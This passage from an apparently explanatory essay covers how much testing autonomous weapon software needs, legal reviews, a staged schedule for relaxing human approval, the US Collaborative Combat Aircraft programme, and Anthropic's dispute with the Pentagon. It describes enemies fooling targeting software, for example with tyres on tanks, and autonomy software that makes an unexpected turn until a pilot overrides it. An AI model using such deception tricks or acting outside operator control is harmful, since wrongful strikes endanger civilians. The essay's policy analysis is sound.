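| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake | Wrongful attacks at that rate among 9,500 harmless contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 9 or 10 |
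| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 1 |

Dividing three by the error rate gives nearly the same answer as the second column. An error rate of 1% would be disastrous in a crowded area, so the evidence a drafter should demand depends on how many harmless objects the aircraft will meet.

A test that allows no mistakes can also fail good software. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the software has about a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 trials. A longer test that allows a few mistakes is fairer, but testers should fix the number of trials and permitted mistakes beforehand. Otherwise, they can keep testing until they get a lucky run.

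A trial counts only if the software had a chance to make the mistake in question. A thousand flights over empty desert don't test how the software handles buses. The trials must also be independent. If testers take ten pictures of each parked lorry, and the software always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, then 3,000 pictures without an error count as only 300 trials. That is enough to rule out an error rate of 1%, but not 0.1%.

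Testers can run most trials without launching a missile by locking the weapons so they cannot fire and recording what the software would have attacked. An AIM-120 air-to-air missile costs roughly $1 million, so 299 launches would cost about $300 million. Live shots are needed mainly to check the launch, the data link and the missile itself.

The public and a statistician may react differently to an accident. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, testers can rule out an error rate above 0.1%. A single wrongful attack raises that limit to about 0.16%. This may be a small change in the evidence, but the attack may still be enough to end public acceptance.

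### What can undo a good test record

These figures hold only for conditions like those in the trials. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), describes test flights of these uncrewed US Air Force jets, which are meant to fly with crewed fighters. On the first live flight of its autonomy software, the aircraft had to hold an altitude and speed inside a marked area, which an ordinary autopilot does easily. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading.

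Search warns against assuming that what is hard for a person is hard for software. A program that has learned to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in an area of another shape. Redrawing Zone K around a village might therefore give the software a boundary that nobody has tested, and a drafter could easily overlook this because the change looks like a safety measure.

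Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes expensive. Five kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 30 combinations, and ruling out a 1% error rate in each takes 8,970 error-free trials in total. It costs less to test fewer combinations and permit attacks only in those.

New software can immediately make the record out of date. Search observes that a program with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" would still err if the latest update contained a bug. In April 2026 General Atomics lost one of its CCA prototypes just after take-off because the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance. The company corrected the software and flights resumed in May, but the flights before the crash could not count as tests of the corrected version.

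The Air Force wants to change CCA software often. In AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), a transcript of an officers' panel, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen hoped that crews could report a fault after a flight and have a fix loaded by the next morning. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, said that one aircraft had just flown with Shield AI's mission software and switched to a second program in flight. A rule for such an aircraft would have to name both the program and its version.

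An enemy can make a system's test record a poor guide to its error rate in combat without altering the software. A trick that fools the system in one of 10,000 test scenes barely affects the measured error rate, but an enemy who discovers it can use it at every site.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* takes an example from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives, and the force needs updated software within hours. The tyres only make the weapon miss targets. The update may be more dangerous to civilians, because software trained to identify a tank under a pile of tyres might also mistake a farm trailer loaded with tyres for a tank.

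US policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The review asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category, and the lawyers may recommend ROE or training to go with it. In the Army, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate the original legal opinion, and a central office must write another. The Lieber Institute's article, by two Army lawyers, says this office cannot keep pace with changes in the field. It proposes three reforms:

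- Lawyers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews.
- Theatre headquarters could review changes to a system whose basic version already has approval.
- A faster central board could use AI to sort the urgent cases.

The article also raises the question of when retraining a system on new enemy tactics should require another review. Retraining it to recognise tanks under tyres arguably leaves the intended use the same, so the old legal opinion might stand even though the error rate had changed, and faster reviews would not fix that. A unit could run thousands of stored recordings through the new version in an afternoon to check whether it had become worse at old tasks. But the recordings would contain few trailers full of tyres, which the new version might mistake for tanks, so the commander should require a person to approve each attack until testers have found some.

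Jonathan Kwik deals with faults that nobody discovers until the weapon is in use. His "iterative assessment", summarised in the Asser Institute's *‘Iterative assessment’* (2025), has two parts, Iterative Review and Iterative Assessment in Deployment. Forces would record how a system performs in the field, look for previously unknown risks, and change their procedures before using it again. Kwik accepts that a first failure may be unforeseeable, but once a risk is known, international humanitarian law obliges the force to prevent the failure from happening again.

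Suppose the aircraft in Zone K attacks a civilian weather radar whose signal resembles one on its list. The commander may have had no way of knowing that it would. But a commander who sends the same version near another weather radar a week later knows about the problem and can't call the result an accident of war. The method works only if somebody finds out what the weapon hit. Central Command, with one person to assess reports of civilian harm, might record the first attack as a success and learn nothing from it.

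### A schedule for loosening the rules

Drafters could tie each new permission to evidence and list in advance the events that would end that permission. The schedule below is an invented example for an aircraft that hunts air-defence radars, and its numbers come from the arithmetic above.

| What the rules permit | Evidence required first | Grounds for reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Shots at test targets on a closed range | Simulations, and flights with dummy weapons | A weapon release without an order |
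| Combat, with a person choosing each target and approving each shot | 299 correct responses to orders, including orders to abort, and no wrong ones | One unapproved shot, or one ignored order to abort |
| Combat, with software proposing targets and a person approving each shot | 3,000 encounters with harmless objects in similar terrain, and no wrongful proposals | More wrongful proposals than the tests predicted, or supervisors who approve without looking |
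| Attacks on listed radars unless a supervisor vetoes them, in areas without civilians | 30,000 such encounters without a mistake, and an exercise against people trying to fool the software | One wrongful attack, a new enemy trick, or an untested update |
| Attacks on listed radars without a link, in a fixed area for a fixed time | Several months of supervised attacks, with a check of what each one hit | One wrongful attack, a new enemy trick, an untested update, or no renewal by a set date |

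Permissions should lapse automatically when one of these events occurs, and an officer should have to sign to restore them. This is because a week's delay in tightening a rule may let every aircraft with the same software repeat the same error, whereas a week's delay in loosening one loses some targets. The lapse should therefore cover all of those aircraft, wherever they are.

An enemy could exploit automatic reversal by faking a civilian casualty to take the veto system out of action for a month. Moving back one row in the table, rather than grounding the aircraft, limits the effect of such a trick, and so does a deadline for the inquiry.

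Not every aircraft should reach the last row of the table. One that searches for lorries near villages might always need human approval, because no feasible number of trials would bring the expected harm low enough. In a desperate war, a commander may move an aircraft down the table with less evidence than the table requires. The schedule would not prevent this, but it would show which evidence was missing and who had accepted the risk.

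### Whether strict rules keep a system from maturing

The software can run on every flight and record what it would have attacked, while a person makes the real decisions. The objection that a very conservative rule could keep an aircraft immature for ever, by denying it experience of firing, is therefore weak when the worry is identification. To take invented numbers, 20 aircraft that each pass 50 harmless objects a day would supply 1,000 trials a day, or 30,000 in a month, though some would not be independent. Crewed aircraft could carry the same sensors and software. Analysts would need to establish what each object really was, because the software and the operator could both be wrong.

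Silent trials cannot reproduce all the conditions of combat. After a first explosion, smoke rises, people run towards the wounded, and vehicles scatter, so the second attack takes place in a scene that the recordings do not contain. Enemies also have little reason to invent tricks against a weapon that never fires. An exercise against a determined opposing team supplies some of this experience, but the rest can only come from combat.

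A sensible approach is to permit a few autonomous attacks where mistakes would do the least harm. Letting an aircraft attack two radars in an empty desert would give it some combat experience and give the enemy a reason to try to deceive it. A total ban on autonomous attacks would lose that evidence, so anyone who supports a ban until the system matures should explain where the evidence will come from.

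### How far the Collaborative Combat Aircraft has got

The Air Force is testing two types of CCA, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. In July 2026 the Fury fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert, and the Vengeance did so in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Both fired at digital targets rather than physical ones. Before the Fury's shot, testers flew it with inert missiles and checked in simulation that it carried out operators' commands precisely.

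Control from a crewed fighter is newer. Crewed fighters flew beside both types in the summer, but their pilots did not control the CCAs (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In early October an F-22 pilot gave one Fury what the Air Force calls high-level directives. The Fury's software determined how to carry them out, and performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In November, CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four CCAs are now in their largest evaluations so far.

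Officials have long said a person will approve weapon release, though their wording has varied. In DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* (2022), Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel imagined a pilot going through possible targets and telling the aircraft which should live and which should die. Major General Scott Jobe promised a human "in or on the loop". The difference matters because "on the loop" usually means command by negation.

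The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* is firmer, stating that the aircraft will not employ weapons autonomously and that only a human operator will decide whether to release a weapon. But it also quotes General Dale White as saying the tests show that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are consistent if the pilot picks one enemy aircraft and the software only steers into position and launches. If the parameters could be "any hostile aircraft in this box", the pilot would be activating a kill box. None of these statements mentions ROE, which would have to set how wide the parameters may be.

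On the invented schedule, the CCA is still in the first row. Its makers designed it to enter combat in the second row, with a person choosing each target. Lazarski recommended starting with total ground control. The Air Force is skipping that step for flying the aircraft but staying close to it for firing weapons.

Australia and Turkey went further in late 2025 by firing at physical targets. In December an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120. A crewed fighter supplied the target data, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot. A few days earlier, the Turkish manufacturer Baykar announced that its Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target over the Black Sea using its own radar and a Turkish missile. These tests covered the missile's flight to the target, which the American shots at digital targets could not do.

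Each of the four shots provides little evidence of reliability, because one success in one trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 95%. The shots also didn't test whether the software could pick out an enemy among airliners and friendly fighters, because the planners had chosen the target in advance. They demonstrated that the equipment works together, which is a necessary step before anyone spends money on hundreds of trials.

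The Air Force is buying aircraft before that evidence is available. It awarded production contracts to both companies in June 2026, a month before either aircraft had fired a missile. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and, according to Stassis, 500 ready for combat by 2032. Buying an airframe early is defensible when its software will keep changing, but a production contract is no reason to relax ROE.

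Pilots' confidence is growing too. Helfrich told the AFA panel that pilots in simulators first wanted to control every detail of the aircraft's behavior. After watching it succeed hundreds of times, they asked for less information and gave it broad instructions, like plays in American football. A few hundred successes can support a claim that the aircraft fails less than 1% of the time in the simulator. Helfrich said real flights had so far matched the simulations, which is encouraging, but those flights were few and simple.

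Search and the panel disagree about what should earn that trust. Jensen thinks it comes from an aircraft repeatedly doing what its pilot expects. Search thinks this wastes the software's main advantage, which is finding solutions the pilot did not foresee, and he wants manuals to teach operators to judge a surprising act on its merits. He has a point about manoeuvres, but a conservative rule for weapons should treat surprise as a reason to hold fire. Search himself does not include choosing targets or firing among the things the software will do.

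### Who decides that a system is ready

The people best placed to judge a system's maturity often have a reason to want a particular answer. The manufacturer knows the software best and wants to sell it. The programme office has a schedule to meet, and a commander in a war wants the weapon now. Congress created an independent testing office in the Pentagon in 1983 partly for this reason, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (Newdick, 2026) reports that US Air Forces in Europe is preparing for European countries to operate aircraft of this kind alongside its own. Each country could set its own standard of proof, so allies may also disagree about whether a system is mature.

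Dividing the judgment of maturity among testers, commanders and politicians would help. Independent testers can report the error rate and the conditions in which they measured it. The commander can then decide whether that rate is acceptable for a particular mission, and answer for the decision. Whether the public will accept the weapon is a matter for elected politicians, not the testers or the commander.

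Anthropic, which supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon, prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

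Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called today's most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make the systems more reliable. He opposed mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, but objected to autonomous weapons mostly because the technology and its safeguards were immature. He gave no error rate and did not say what test result would change his mind.

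The government argued about authority instead. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. In court, its lawyer said the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might draw new red lines later. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that did not trust the company could simply stop buying from it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

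The department went much further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that the department had relied on two laws. Two courts therefore heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results.

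Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful and called the government's conduct retaliation against a critic. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that it was the Secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

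OpenAI reached a different outcome with a similar limit. *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (Forecast International, 2026) reports that on 28 February the company announced a Pentagon agreement barring the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The report found it unclear why the Pentagon would accept this limit from one company and not the other. The part of the contract that OpenAI published refers to Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon may have seen the limit as its own policy rather than a supplier's veto.

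Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. A supplier may know more than anyone about how its model fails, but it does not see the missions, and Anthropic's prohibition would apply equally to a radar in an empty desert and a lorry in a village. The department sees the missions, but "any lawful use" sets no standard of reliability. A contract could require the supplier to disclose known faults and test results for every version, and have independent testers measure the error rate for each mission. The Air Force could ask for the same terms from Shield AI and Collins, whose software already flies the CCA.
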